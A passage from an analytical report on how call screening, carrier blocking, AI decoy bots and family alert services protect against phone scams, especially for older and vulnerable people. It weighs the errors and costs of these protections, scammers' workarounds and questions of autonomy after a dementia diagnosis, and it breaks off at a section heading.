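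When the caller did answer the questions, the phone rang normally and later showed the missed call with a transcript. The failure therefore affected callers who had left no message and so most needed a call back. The tests involved only one person's devices, and Apple may have fixed the problem in the year or more since.

Other reports are harder to interpret. In *ios 26 not turning call filtering off* (2025), an iPhone owner complained that a return call from Apple Support went straight to voicemail even though they had turned call filtering off. In *iPhone* (2025), a user reported that all of a blind friend's calls from unsaved numbers went to voicemail after the update to iOS 26. The user suspected a conflict with VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, but nobody confirmed it. The friend may have had the setting to silence unknown callers on, which a blind person could find harder to notice.

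### How many calls screening costs

Nooks' *Early Data on iOS Call Screening* gives the earliest large set of figures. Nooks sells calling software to sales teams, and its data covered millions of calls that more than 1,000 customers made in the two weeks after Apple released iOS 26 in September 2025. Only 2.5% of the calls reached a voice assistant, and the share that connected fell by 0.1 percentage points.

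Nooks concluded that screening had little effect, but this may be because few people used it rather than because callers easily got past it. If sales teams normally reached somebody on 5% of their calls, and screening stopped all of the 2.5% of calls that met an assistant, the connection rate would fall by only about 0.1 points, to 4.9%. The data also can't isolate the effect of Apple's assistant, because some of the assistants were Google's, which existed before iOS 26.

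Nooks' own analysis of more than 7,000 calls answered by an assistant supports this reading. Even the most successful kind of opening got through only 11.6% of the time. The phone's owner may want most sales calls stopped. A clinic would presumably get through more often, since patients have a reason to accept its calls.

Screening also became more common. Convoso, another vendor, reports in *The Rise of Consumer Call Screening* that about 10% of outbound calls reached a screening system by January 2026. The two companies have different customers, so the rise from 2.5% to 10% is only a rough guide to the trend. Their interests also differ, since Nooks wants its customers to keep making cold calls, while Convoso's article offers advice on protecting contact rates, which is more persuasive if the threat looks large.

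CampaignHQ, a company that places calls for political campaigns, found no significant disruption six months after the release of iOS 26, according to Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts*. But its evidence includes answer rates, which screening can distort. Hiya's *Apple's iOS26 Call Screening* explains that a call may count as answered once the caller speaks to the assistant, even if the phone's owner never picks up. A company's answer rate could therefore rise while it reaches fewer people.

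Predictions differ on how much screening will hurt polling. In *iOS 26 Call Screening*, Voxco, which sells survey software, predicts only a subtle shift. The pollsters in NOTUS's *Apple's New iOS Update Could Further Damage an Already Struggling Polling Industry* are more worried. A business can ask its customers to save its number, but a pollster who calls a random sample of voters has no earlier contact with them. Pollsters can instead survey volunteers who sign up online, but then they don't know each person's chance of being in the sample, which makes it harder to show that the sample represents the public.

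No published study appears to measure how many calls from hospitals, clinics, pharmacies or social services fail because of iOS 26, but health organisations are concerned. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center asks patients to save its numbers, and lists separate ones for general calls, same-day surgery, outpatient surgery and endoscopy. Spruce Health, which provides phone and messaging services to medical practices, suggests that practices ask new patients to save their numbers when they register. This is sensible advice, but hard for someone with memory loss to follow.

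In the University of Pennsylvania's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments*, a trial that didn't involve call screening, some patients got automated calls as well as text reminders, while others got only the texts. The results imply that the calls would lead to 19,000 more completed appointments per million new appointment slots. If screening made one in ten of those calls useless, patients would miss about 1,900 more appointments per million slots. Screening could easily have this effect, because a recorded reminder can't answer a screening assistant's questions.

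### The iOS 27 block on call forwarding

A protection can also cut off a service that somebody needs to use the phone at all. Some voicemail services, and at least one app that captions calls for people who can't hear them, rely on call forwarding, which scammers can also use to redirect a victim's calls to themselves.

Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026 (Hall, 2026, *iOS 27 now available*). In *iOS 27*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a voicemail service reported that the update stopped the service's app from turning on call forwarding. The app opens the iPhone's Phone app with a special dialling code, which iOS 27 blocked with the warning "Malicious link blocked". Customers had no way to continue, and the developer asked whether a legitimate service could get an exemption.

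An Apple engineer replied that the change was unsurprising. Apple had already documented that the Phone app wouldn't dial such codes from a link, to prevent malicious redirection of calls, but the phone's behaviour had varied over the years. Developers had therefore built services on something Apple had never fully supported. When an update breaks one of these services, a deaf customer can lose their captions.

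A second Apple engineer later wrote that iOS 27.1 should solve the problem. But the captioning app's developer reported that the phone still blocked the forwarding and that only the warning had changed, to "Call Forwarding Link Blocked", which no longer suggests that the app is malicious. The developer filed a bug report and described "a lot of friction" for users.

It is unclear whether the captioning app works again. Apple released the final version of iOS 27.1 only for the foldable iPhone Duo (Tsai, 2026, *iOS 27.1*). On November 9 it released iOS 27.2.1 with bug fixes and security improvements (Hardy, 2026, *iPhone, iPad and Mac get a round of bug fixes*). By November 20, nobody in the forum discussion had reported that the app was working again.

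Apple's protections had already interfered with forwarding a year earlier. Truecaller's *My Assistant isn't working on iOS 26* explains that Apple's call screening stops the forwarding that Truecaller's own screening assistant depends on. Truecaller tells its customers to turn Apple's feature off. Those customers can replace one screening assistant with another, but a deaf person may have no good substitute for a captioning service.

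A button to continue anyway would restore the captions, but a scammer could coach a victim into pressing it. The exemption the voicemail developer asked for looks better. Apple could check a captioning or voicemail service once and then allow forwarding only to that service's numbers. Scammers still couldn't forward a victim's calls to themselves unless they got a fake service approved.

### Why vulnerable people lose more

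The same error rate harms some people far more than others. Suppose a filter stops 5% of legitimate calls from unsaved numbers. A healthy 45-year-old who gets two important calls a month from such numbers would miss about one a year. An 82-year-old with home care, several specialists and a pharmacy that delivers might get 20 a month, and would miss 12 a year. These figures are invented, but people with more health and care needs tend to deal with more organisations, each of which may call from several numbers.

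A lost call can also do more harm to someone who doesn't use the internet and may rely on the phone. A younger person who misses a clinic's call may see the appointment online. In the University of Pennsylvania trial, automated calls reduced missed appointments most among the quarter of patients at highest risk of missing them. Appointment completion rose most among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap. If screening interfered with such calls equally often for everyone, these patients would lose the most.

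Few people notice when a legitimate call is blocked. Money lost to a scammer may show up on a bank statement, but a call that never rang leaves nothing to find. A patient may think the clinic forgot to call, while the clinic thinks the patient didn't answer. Press Ganey, which runs patient surveys, notes that organisations often can't see which of their messages a phone has filtered out.

Filters can become too strict because people complain about spam that gets through but can't complain about a call they never knew about. Large businesses track their answer rates, so they may notice a sudden fall and object to a wrong label, but a district nurse who gets no answer will probably just try the next patient.

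### Emergency exceptions and redress

FCC rules protect calls to 911 and other emergency calls from blocking. The iPhone pauses screening for 24 hours after an emergency call, but only on the phone that made the call. If a man collapses in the street and a stranger calls an ambulance, his wife's iPhone keeps screening, and the hospital has to answer the assistant's questions before her phone rings. If she silences unknown callers, the hospital's call goes to voicemail.

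Cloud Communications Alliance's *The FCC Requires Blocking Notification Using SIP Code 603* points out that an honest caller can ask a carrier to correct a block, but first has to find out that the call was blocked and who blocked it. Since March 25, 2026, a carrier that blocks an internet call based on its analytics must immediately return a standard code, 603+. The code includes a web address, email address or phone number for disputing the block, according to CompliancePoint's *SIP 603+*. Every company along the route must pass the code back unchanged.

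The caller can then file a dispute. CMS Internet, a small US provider, asks for the caller's number, the number they called, the time of the call and any supporting documents. FCC rules require a status update within 24 hours. That is fast for a business with a continuing problem, but a nurse who needs to reach a patient the same afternoon can't wait that long.

The process suits call centres better than individuals, because a call centre can use software to read the code, while a nurse at a desk phone may only notice that the call failed. The code also applies only to blocks based on analytics, so a clinic whose new number is still on a do-not-originate list might not receive it.

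Callers have weaker protection against a wrong spam label than against a wrong block. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* covers both, but the industry adopted them voluntarily. The FCC's redress rules apply to phone companies, so they offer little help to callers screened out by an iPhone or a Pixel.

If a customer asks, their carrier must provide a list of the calls it blocked through any service that the customer turned on or could have turned off. A daughter who manages her mother's phone account could check the list every month for calls from her mother's clinic. But she would have to know that the list exists, and it wouldn't include calls that her mother ignored because of how they were labeled.

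The FCC lacks good data on these errors. In September, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) proposed a public scorecard that would rate carriers partly on how often they block legitimate calls, and asked where data on wrongly blocked calls could come from. Carriers could show a random sample of customers their own blocked calls, with the callers' names where possible, and ask which ones they had wanted. If customers had wanted 2% of them, a carrier that blocked a million calls would have stopped about 20,000 legitimate ones.

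## How scammers get around a screened phone line

Carrier checks, screening assistants and Google's Scam Detection work on incoming calls over the phone network. A scammer can avoid them by calling through a messaging app, by getting the victim to make the call, or by putting a malicious app on the victim's phone to redirect calls.

| Route | Defences it avoids | Defences that may still work |
|---|---|---|
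| Call inside a messaging app | Call signatures, spam labels, call screening, Scam Detection | Payment checks, calling back |
| Victim calls the scammer | The same | Text filters, warnings before dialling, payment checks |
| App redirects the victim's calls | The same, plus calling back from that phone | Carrier checks for infected phones, payment checks |

### Calls inside messaging apps

WhatsApp and Telegram calls cross the network as ordinary internet data, so phone companies don't sign or label them. Call screening and Scam Detection work in the phone's own calling app, so they don't cover these calls either.

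The evidence that scammers are moving to these apps comes mostly from people who fight fraud. James Roberts, head of fraud at Australia's Commonwealth Bank, says in the bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) that he sees scams shifting from SMS to iMessage and RCS. He gives no figures and is describing written messages. ReverseAU's *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers* lists a request to continue on WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal among the signs people often report after a first phone call. Scam Detection could then analyse only the opening call, and the request for money would come later in the app. Neither source counts the calls that move to an app, so the size of the problem is unknown.

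### Calls that the victim places

Scammers can get around call screening by using a text message or online advert to get the victim to call them. In 2021 Seong Dohyun (a pseudonym), a 68-year-old in Seoul, got a text about an overseas withdrawal and called the number it gave. A supposed card company adviser offered to alert prosecutors, and a "prosecutor" rang about four minutes later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Brazen Voice Phishing Scammer... Started Losing Money on the Spot*. Screening might not have helped with that incoming call either, because Seong was expecting to hear from a prosecutor.

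Asia Business Daily's *Damage from January to August Nearly Matches Last Year's Total* reports that South Korea's internet agency recorded 503,300 cases of text message fraud in 2023. About 350,000 of them impersonated public institutions, nearly 20 times as many as in 2022. The total is a poor measure of how many people made a call, because many such texts contain a link instead of a phone number. It also leaves out adverts.

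SK Telecom's app warns users when they dial a number already linked to spam or phishing, and in February 2026 LG U+ was planning a similar warning, according to Kim. Like spam labels, these warnings work only until the scammer changes numbers.

### Apps that redirect calls to the scammer

In late February 2025, police and LG U+ staff visited a customer in Seoul who was about to transfer a large sum. A gang had taken control of the customer's phone after a call about a bank card the customer had never ordered. When the customer dialled 112, the Korean police number, the gang answered. The customer therefore thought the real officers were scammers and believed them only after going with them to a police station, according to Asia Business Daily's *Customer Almost Transferred Money to Voice Phishing Group, Protected by LG U+*.

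Korean police found that these malicious apps held a list of about 80 real numbers belonging to police, prosecutors and the financial regulator. Asia Business Daily's *Will You Become the Star of 'That Voice'?* reports that the apps could redirect a victim's call to any of those numbers so that it reached the gang, or display one of the numbers when the gang called. So calling back on a known number, the best simple defence against a fake grandson, makes this scam more convincing.

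The apps can also support the scammer's story in other ways. In June 2026 an 80-year-old in Goyang checked a fake Supreme Prosecutors' Office website and found their own name beside a case number. Police noticed that the phone was connecting to a malicious site. By the time they arrived, the couple had gathered their life savings of 1.5 billion won (about $1.1 million) into one account. Police removed the app and had the account frozen (Yoo, 2026, *Elderly Couple Saved from 1.5 Billion Won Voice Phishing Scam*). The same police unit had reached more than 400 potential victims since February.

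Older figures suggest a few groups supply most of these apps. According to Asia Business Daily's *Secretly Taking Photos and Impersonating Phone Numbers*, South Korea's Financial Security Institute collected 4,945 different ones in the first nine months of 2021, and three groups had made and distributed 92% of them. The police loss totals don't show how many victims had such an app on their phone.

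A malicious app has to exchange data with a server the gang controls, and a carrier can detect that traffic. SK Telecom uses an AI agent to take apart apps that police have seized and find the servers' addresses. The company then tells police which customers' phones have connected to them. The two organisations say they identified 475 servers and prevented losses for 643 people in three months (Choi, 2026, *SKT and National Police Agency Use AI to Block Voice Phishing*).

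Their estimate of 163.8 billion won in savings a year works out to a loss of about 64 million won for each of 643 people a quarter. The average loss per case in the first nine months of 2026 was only 45 million won, which would reduce the total to about 116 billion. Both totals also assume that everyone would have paid, which is more reasonable here than for KT's call alerts because someone who has installed the gang's app is already following its instructions. But 643 people is about a fifth of the voice phishing cases reported nationwide in an average quarter of 2026, so some of them would probably have escaped anyway.

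Warning these victims is difficult because the gang may control their calls and texts. SK Telecom's app alerts users when another app intercepts a call. LG U+ sends a message through KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app, when it finds that a customer's phone has contacted a gang's server, according to 박 (2026), in *LGU+, 추석 연휴 보이스피싱 차단...AI로 악성 앱 서버 추적*. The message tells customers to go to a police station or an LG U+ shop, and to report the problem from a different phone. Both alerts still appear on the infected phone, and a victim who distrusts a police officer at the door may also distrust a message. A visit costs far more than a message, but it is the only one of these methods with documented cases of stopping a transfer.

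### What a scam call costs and earns

Whether scammers bother to find another route depends on how much screening costs them. A simple formula for the profit from a batch of calls is

*A* × (*v* × *L* − *c*),

where *A* is the number of calls answered, *v* the share of those people who pay, *L* the average loss and *c* the cost of each conversation. It leaves out dialling, because internet calling reaches thousands of numbers for a few cents, according to Malwarebytes' *AI robocalls* (2026). Dialling 100,000 numbers would cost a few dollars at most.

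Suppose people answer 10% of a scammer's 100,000 calls, one in 500 of those who answer pays, and the average loss is $2,500. A conversation costs $4 with a human caller and $0.40 with an AI caller.

| | Conversations | Victims | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human callers | 10,000 | 20 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Human callers, screening halves answers | 5,000 | 10 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
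| AI callers | 10,000 | 20 | $50,000 | $4,000 | $46,000 |
| AI callers, screening halves answers | 5,000 | 10 | $25,000 | $2,000 | $23,000 |

With both changes, the calls produce half as many victims but more than twice the original profit. If AI callers persuaded only half as many people as human callers do, the profit would still be $10,500, slightly above the original.

These inputs are invented, but the AI cost is close to a real estimate. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), which introduced the research system ViKing, estimated that each call would cost an attacker about $0.39, 72% of it for synthetic speech. For email, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found full automation more profitable than any method that used human labour, but it left out the time needed to turn a click into money.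 In a phone scam, the equivalent step is most of the work.

Screening alone can't make these calls unprofitable, because it reduces income and conversation costs by the same proportion. Reducing the share of people who pay can make them unprofitable. Human callers lose money once fewer than one person in 625 pays, and AI callers once fewer than one in 6,250 does. Warnings and payment delays that would have ruined a human call centre might therefore leave an automated one in business.

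The example also assumes that screening blocks calls to likely victims and cautious people equally often. If it blocked only calls to people who would have hung up anyway, human callers would still find all 20 victims and would save $20,000 on wasted conversations, tripling their profit. Families and carers can make this less likely by turning on screening for the people most likely to pay.

### Bots that keep scammers talking

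A decoy bot wastes a scammer's time by posing as a potential victim. It occupies the expensive human callers whom scammers reserve for the few people who might fall for the scam (ISPreview, 2025).

The UK mobile operator O2 launched Daisy, an AI "granny" that acts as a decoy, in November 2024. By January 2025 Daisy had spoken to more than 1,000 scam callers and kept several of them on the line for 40 minutes at a time, according to Virgin Media O2. One call passed through four fraudsters. Some fraudsters began to recognise Daisy, so a decoy probably needs new voices and stories to keep working.

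For comparison, *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023) collected 341 YouTube recordings of people pretending to be victims. The calls averaged about 16 minutes, but performers tend to publish their best ones.

Apate.ai, which grew out of Macquarie University in Sydney, supplies decoy bots to banks and phone companies. Its longest call lasted 54 minutes, and its bots take up 600 hours of scammers' time a month, about the working time of four full-time callers, according to *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots* from Australia's Economic Accelerator. The company also says that one phone company uses its technology to block almost 10,000 scam calls a day. If bots answered all of those, the average conversation would last about seven seconds, so either the bots answer only a small share or most scammers hang up at once.

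Apate.ai estimates that it prevents more than A$1.7 million in losses a month, based on an average loss of A$2,365. That is about 720 scams a month, or one for every 50 minutes of conversation with a bot. At that rate, a scammer talking to real people would take in more than A$2,800 an hour, which is hard to believe when most people hang up. The true savings are probably much smaller.

National figures don't show whether disruption work like Apate.ai's reduces scam losses. Australians' reported losses fell by 25.9% in 2024, and the National Anti-Scam Centre partly credited such work. They rose by 7.8% in 2025, although Commonwealth Bank had begun using thousands of Apate.ai's bots that year.

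Decoys may do more good by collecting information than by wasting scammers' time. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) reports interviews with people who bait scammers. Most of them counted wasted time as one sign of success, but they also wanted payment details and phone numbers that somebody could act on. ReverseAU, summarising an Australian Financial Review report, describes a scammer posing as Elon Musk who exchanged 258 messages with one of Commonwealth Bank's decoys over 48 hours. The scammer wanted bitcoin but eventually supplied an Australian bank account, probably a mule account (one that scammers use to receive stolen money). The bank can flag such an account before real victims pay into it.

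### Decoys against software

When a decoy bot answers a call made by a scammer's software, the scammer loses only the cost of the call, because the software can start another conversation while the bot keeps the first one going. Commonwealth Bank (2025) argued at the launch of its bots that every minute a scammer spends with one is a minute not spent on an Australian. That holds for a human caller, who can have only one conversation at a time.

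In the worked example, suppose a conversation with a decoy lasts long enough to cost the scammer ten times as much as an ordinary one. Human callers earn an average of $1 from each ordinary conversation and lose $40 on each decoy, so one decoy for every 40 real people wipes out their profit. AI callers earn $4.60 and lose $4, so more than half of their conversations would have to be with decoys to wipe out their profit.

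A more detailed simulation gives a similar threshold. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a scammer who keeps reassessing whether the other party is a real victim and gives up if a decoy seems too likely. Scamming became unprofitable once decoys made up 55% to 60% of contacts, a share no phone company is close to. The decoys collected the most information when they made up about 45% of contacts, because above that level the scammer grew suspicious and abandoned more conversations.

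In the simulation, when the cost of a conversation fell to an eighth of its original level, the scammer's average earnings per conversation rose by 37%. But the scammer also stayed longer with decoys, which obtained payment details in 32.1% of their conversations, up from 21.8%. The scammer's 50 mule accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758.

Satyam and colleagues' simulation suggests that decoys could still hurt automated scammers by exposing their accounts. It probably exaggerates the damage, because its scammers can't replace lost accounts. In South Korea, voice phishing losses reached a record in 2025 even though banks froze many accounts. The researchers also chose most of the simulation's values themselves, so its thresholds are not forecasts for real scams.

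### Whether protection moves fraud elsewhere

*Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) argues that a blocked scammer can move to a new target at almost no cost. The paper designs decoys as an alternative to blocking and didn't measure this cost, but simple arithmetic supports the claim. Suppose a call centre has enough staff for 10,000 conversations, and screening halves the number of people who answer. For a few dollars more, the centre can dial 200,000 numbers instead of 100,000. It again has 10,000 conversations and finds 20 victims, all of whom either had no screening or had screening that let the call through.

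If scammers replaced every blocked call with a call to someone else, screening would protect its users without reducing the total number of victims. Calls stopped later are harder to replace, because the scammer has already spent staff time on them, though this advantage shrinks when software does the talking. In practice, scammers probably couldn't replace every blocked call, because they would eventually run out of new people to call.

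There is some evidence from South Korea that fraud moves between types of scam. Based on figures from Digital Today, voice phishing losses from October 2025 to January 2026 were about 100 billion won lower than a year earlier. In February, police warned that investment chatroom, romance, side-job and fake-order scams were increasing (Financial News, *New Scams Surge Around Lunar New Year Holiday*, 2026). Total fraud losses fell if losses to these scams rose by less than 100 billion won over the same four months, but the warning alone doesn't show whether they did.

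In Nagano, a prefecture in central Japan, however, social media fraud seems to have added to phone scams rather than replaced them, though the numbers are small. Cases of investment and romance fraud on social media rose from 40 in the first four months of 2025 to 83 in the same months of 2026, judging by the changes reported in Nagano Prefecture's *「電話でお金詐欺（特殊詐欺）」被害状況（R8.４末暫定値）* (2026). All other cases in the count, mostly phone scams, barely changed, from 87 to 86. Phone scams should have fallen if scammers had simply moved to social media.

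The same figures include scams in which the caller posed as a police officer. Of the 22 victims in their twenties to fifties, 19 got the call on a mobile phone, while 12 of the 14 victims aged 60 or over got it on a landline, which Pixel, iPhone and Galaxy protections don't cover. The prefecture advises mobile users to block scammers' numbers with an app, and landline users to have international calls stopped.

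Displacement can also make a protection look better than it is. Suppose two groups of phone owners, equal in size, each have 100 scam victims a year, and only one group gets a new detector. If scammers move on to the other group, the next year might bring 60 victims with the detector and 140 without it. Comparing the groups would show 57% fewer victims among people with the detector, although the total is still 200. The test proposed earlier, which would use the staggered release of Samsung's updates, could have this problem. Researchers could reduce it by comparing whole regions with early and late access and counting every kind of fraud in each.

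## Who decides whom to trust: the person, the family or the software

Every protection against scam calls takes some decisions away from the phone's owner and leaves others. The table compares the main systems.

| System | Evidence it uses | What it does | Default | Who can turn it off | Who may learn of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carrier labels and blocks | Number, signature, calling pattern | Labels or blocks | Varies | Customer, for optional services | Carrier, if a caller disputes it |
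| iPhone call screening | Caller's answer | Questions | Off | Owner | Owner, from the call list |
| Pixel automatic screening | Number, caller's answer | Questions, may hang up | Off | Owner | Owner, from the call list |
| Galaxy call screening | Caller's answer | Questions | Off | Owner | Owner, from the call list |
| Google's Scam Detection on Pixels | Conversation | Warns | Off | Owner | Owner |
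| Samsung's detector in South Korea | Conversation | Warns in two stages | On | Owner | Owner |
| Korean carriers' apps | Conversation, in some cases the voice | Warn; two also text relatives | Owner installs an app | Owner | Owner, relatives |
| Android's fake call detection | Reply from the contact's phone | Warns | On | Owner | Owner, by asking the contact |
| Apple's Trust Insights | How the owner uses the phone | Lets a bank warn or delay | Off | Owner, after a wait | Bank and Apple, from fraud reports |

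Anyone who can unlock the phone can usually change these settings too, including relatives who want to help and relatives who want the owner's money.

In most rows, only the owner can notice a mistake, and a deceived owner may be the last to realise. Reports to an outside body help only if they contain enough information to investigate. South Korea's internet agency has long received complaints from Samsung phones, but 최 reports that the agency struggled to analyse calls when users had not recorded them or attached the recording.

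### Choosing in advance

A scam works by impairing the victim's judgement when they need it. In Apple's presentation of Trust Insights, an engineering manager describes the problem for banks: "Authentication confirms who, but not whether they're acting freely." A woman is better able to choose a protection on a quiet afternoon than with a fake prosecutor on the line. If she makes that choice binding in advance, ethicists call it a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders.

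A person's earlier choice of whom to trust can matter during a scam. The LG U+ customer who took real police officers for scammers already trusted the gang more than the people who had come to help, so asking the customer again whom to trust would have been useless.

Some protections restrict the owner only briefly. Google (2025) describes Android protections that block certain risky security actions during a call with someone who isn't a saved contact. The owner can still take those actions after the call. If the owner opens a participating bank's app while sharing the screen with an unknown caller, the phone only warns them and offers a button that ends both the call and the sharing.

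Other protections give the user less room to disagree. SK Telecom introduced a service that blocks calls both to and from numbers reported to the police, according to Koo's *Blocking Police-Reported Voice Phishing Numbers" SKT Offers Number Blocking Service*. This can save a victim who is about to call a scammer back, but a mistaken report could also stop a customer from reaching an honest business. Samsung planned to go further in One UI 9.0 by preventing confirmed phishing apps from running even after the owner has installed them, as Han (2026) reports in *Galaxy Completely Blocks 'Phishing Apps' from Installation to Execution... Security AI Enhanced*. Few owners would object to that if the app really is malicious.

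The main argument against delegation is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even if they make bad decisions. A filter can also make a lonely person lonelier. Someone whose phone rings twice a week may enjoy talking to a pollster, and software can't detect that. Supporters of delegation can reply that losing one's savings also takes away control, since a man who can no longer afford home care has fewer choices than one who has to wait an hour for a bank transfer.

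Protection can also be humiliating. In January 2025, the carrier LG U+ urged customers to install a spam-blocking app on their parents' phones (LG유플러스, 2025). The advice is practical, but it is addressed to the children, and a parent who discovers the app later may reasonably conclude that the family no longer trusts their judgement. Offering the same protection to customers of every age would carry less stigma.

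People may also get worse at checking callers if software does it for them. In August 2026, the Korean trade body KAIT held two days of advanced training for instructors who teach people how to avoid AI-enabled fraud, including impersonation of relatives (박, 2026, *가족 목소리까지 베끼는 AI 피싱…KAIT, 노년층 피해 막는다*). Such lessons are easier to remember with practice, but practising on real scam calls is dangerous, and someone with dementia may not retain the lesson even after many calls. A family could rehearse calling back while keeping the filter on.

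A person can also provide the outside judgement a victim has lost. In June 2026 a customer in their 70s asked a phone shop in Jeju to remove their SIM card. The manager thought the request was odd, switched the phone to flight mode and found a malicious app and messages from scammers. The manager also checked the spouse's phone and prevented a loss of about 60 million won, according to 서울신문's *“유심 빼달라” 한마디에 이상한 예감… 이통사 점장, 6000만원 보이스피싱 막았다* (2026). The manager saw far more of the couple's private lives than a warning on the phone would have required, but could ask questions and persuade them face to face.

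### Decisions after a dementia diagnosis

A dementia diagnosis does not by itself settle who should control the phone. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to assume that an adult can make a decision unless they establish otherwise. Before concluding that someone can't decide, they must take all practicable steps to help that person do so, and they can't treat an unwise choice alone as proof of incapacity. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a person may be unable to manage investments but able to decide whether strangers' calls should ring.

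The Act also says that someone who can remember the relevant information only briefly may still be able to decide. This helps with call screening, because a daughter can explain the choice to her mother in two minutes. She could play her a screened call and an unscreened one, ask which she prefers, and ask again another day. If her mother gave the same answer both times, that would be good evidence of what she wants, even if she didn't remember the first conversation.

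This approach, in which other people help but the person decides, is called supported decision-making. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to provide such support, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and regular review of any measures. Few family arrangements for managing a relative's phone meet that standard. A son who sets up a filter once and never mentions it again has replaced his mother's decision with his own, even if he meant well.

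The hardest case is a person who chose a protection while well and now wants it removed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier wishes of someone with dementia should prevail, because they formed those wishes when they could still judge their life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should give more weight to the person's current experience and interests.

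For phone protections, the answer should depend on how the restriction affects the person now. If a father is upset every day because his friends' calls don't ring, Dresser's argument is stronger, and the family can save the friends' numbers or turn screening off. If he demands his money while a stranger is telling him what to say, the objection may be the scammer's rather than his own. A short wait, such as the cooldown in Trust Insights, helps to tell these cases apart without deciding whether his past or present wishes should take priority.

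### Trusting the calls that get through

A good filter gives people a reason to trust the calls that reach them. Suppose 20 of every 100 calls from strangers to an older man are scams, and a filter stops 16 of them without stopping any legitimate calls. The share of scams among those calls that still reach him falls from 20% to about 5%. He can reasonably worry less about each call, but he still needs to be cautious.

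The filter would make him worse off only if his new confidence outweighed the drop in scam calls. If a filter catches a share *r* of scams, this happens when his chance of falling for each remaining scam rises by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − *r*).

Suppose he used to fall for 1% of scam calls. If the filter catches 80% of them, he would have to fall for more than 5% of the rest to be scammed more often than he was without it. If it catches only half, the threshold is 2%. The calls that get through may also be more convincing than those the filter stopped, so his rate could rise part of the way to the threshold even if he were as careful as before.

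The best evidence that missing warnings can create false confidence comes from news headlines. *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, found that people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. People who saw warnings on some false headlines were willing to share 36.2% of the false headlines that had none. They seem to have treated a missing warning as a mild endorsement. The result suggests that a phone should show which calls it could not check, but not that filters do more harm than good. The increase is much smaller than the fivefold rise in the example, and people lose nothing by sharing a headline.

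Older people may be more likely to trust screening software when it is wrong. In *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system*, Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) gave older and younger adults an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. The older adults trusted it more, relied on it more and made more errors as a result. The study tested medication management, not call screening, and people in a laboratory are calmer than people who are told on the phone that a grandson is in jail. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that older users will notice when the software fails.

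Descriptions of these products can encourage too much trust. The Korea Daily's *Call Screening* (2026) presents screening on iPhones, Galaxies and Pixels as a way to block scammers. But Asia Economy's *AI Filters Voice Phishing and Spam"... Samsung Galaxy Adds New Security Features* notes that Apple's assistant leaves the owner to spot the scam. Google warns that Scam Detection misses some scams and that people should always be careful with unknown numbers, but the warning is on a help page that many users will never open.

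Warnings that include a reason, as KT's now do, leave users more room to judge for themselves. In November 2026, LG U+ also began showing the reason for a warning and the suspected type of scam, such as a kidnapping threat. A user who knows that their daughter is in the next room can then dismiss a caller who claims to have kidnapped her.

### When the software tells the family

On April 27, 2026, SK Telecom announced Family Care, which alerts a user's relatives or friends when its app detects suspected voice phishing. Users can register up to ten "guardians", who get the alert by text on any carrier, according to DigitalToday. LG U+ launched a similar service in November, also for up to ten relatives, and its shop staff help customers set it up.

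The person who reads an on-screen warning is the one being deceived. An alert to a relative addresses this weakness, but the relative still has to get through. A mother who is talking to a scammer may ignore her son's call, so a neighbour who can knock on the door may be a more useful guardian than a son in another city.

Relatives can be deceived as well. Deborah Del Mastro's husband joined her during the call and also sent money. The daughter whom the caller claimed to be holding could have ended the scam. Families should register the people a scammer is most likely to impersonate, since a message from the real daughter would be more persuasive than repeated warnings.

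The relative needs to know that the software suspects a scam and when the call began. The suspected type of scam would also help, because a fake kidnapping requires a different response from a fake investment. A transcript would also reveal the person's debts, illnesses and opinions of the relative. Even a short alert, if sent by mistake during a call about an unpaid bill, could reveal to ten people that a father is behind on his payments.

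Such errors may be rare. If SK Telecom's detector raised one false alarm per 41,000 calls, the higher of the two estimates for KT, someone with ten calls a day would trigger one about every 11 years. But SK Telecom's announcement gives no error rate. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026) classes the launch itself as an "incident" but describes only harm that the service might prevent, so it does little to show how often the detector is wrong.

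Both carriers' services also notify the family when the user calls 112, the Korean police number, or 119, for fire and ambulance. SK Telecom's app does this only on Android phones. These alerts can help if the person has fallen, or if a malicious app has redirected a police call to a gang. But if a woman calls the police because her son is stealing from her, the service could alert him at the same moment.

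AARP, a US organisation for older people, estimated in *The Scope of Elder Financial Exploitation* (2023) that people aged 60 and over lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation, including $20.3 billion to people they know. These totals are uncertain because they rely on assumptions about how many cases go unreported. Even so, a service that treats relatives as protectors by default will sometimes put the wrong person in charge.

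An exploitative relative could misuse ordinary call protections too. A son who controls the phone could silence unknown callers so that the bank's fraud team never gets through, or block a friend who has become suspicious of him. The settings would look the same as those a well-meaning carer would choose.

The owner should therefore choose the guardians, preferably without any of them in the room. SK Telecom already lets users choose an acquaintance instead of a relative. LG U+'s shop staff are well placed to ask a customer privately, although a relative may have brought the customer in. Alerts about calls to the police should require a separate choice, and a regular message telling the owner who receives alerts would also help. None of this would protect someone too frightened of their son to leave him off the list, and that person is safer with no family alerts.

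### On by default or off by default

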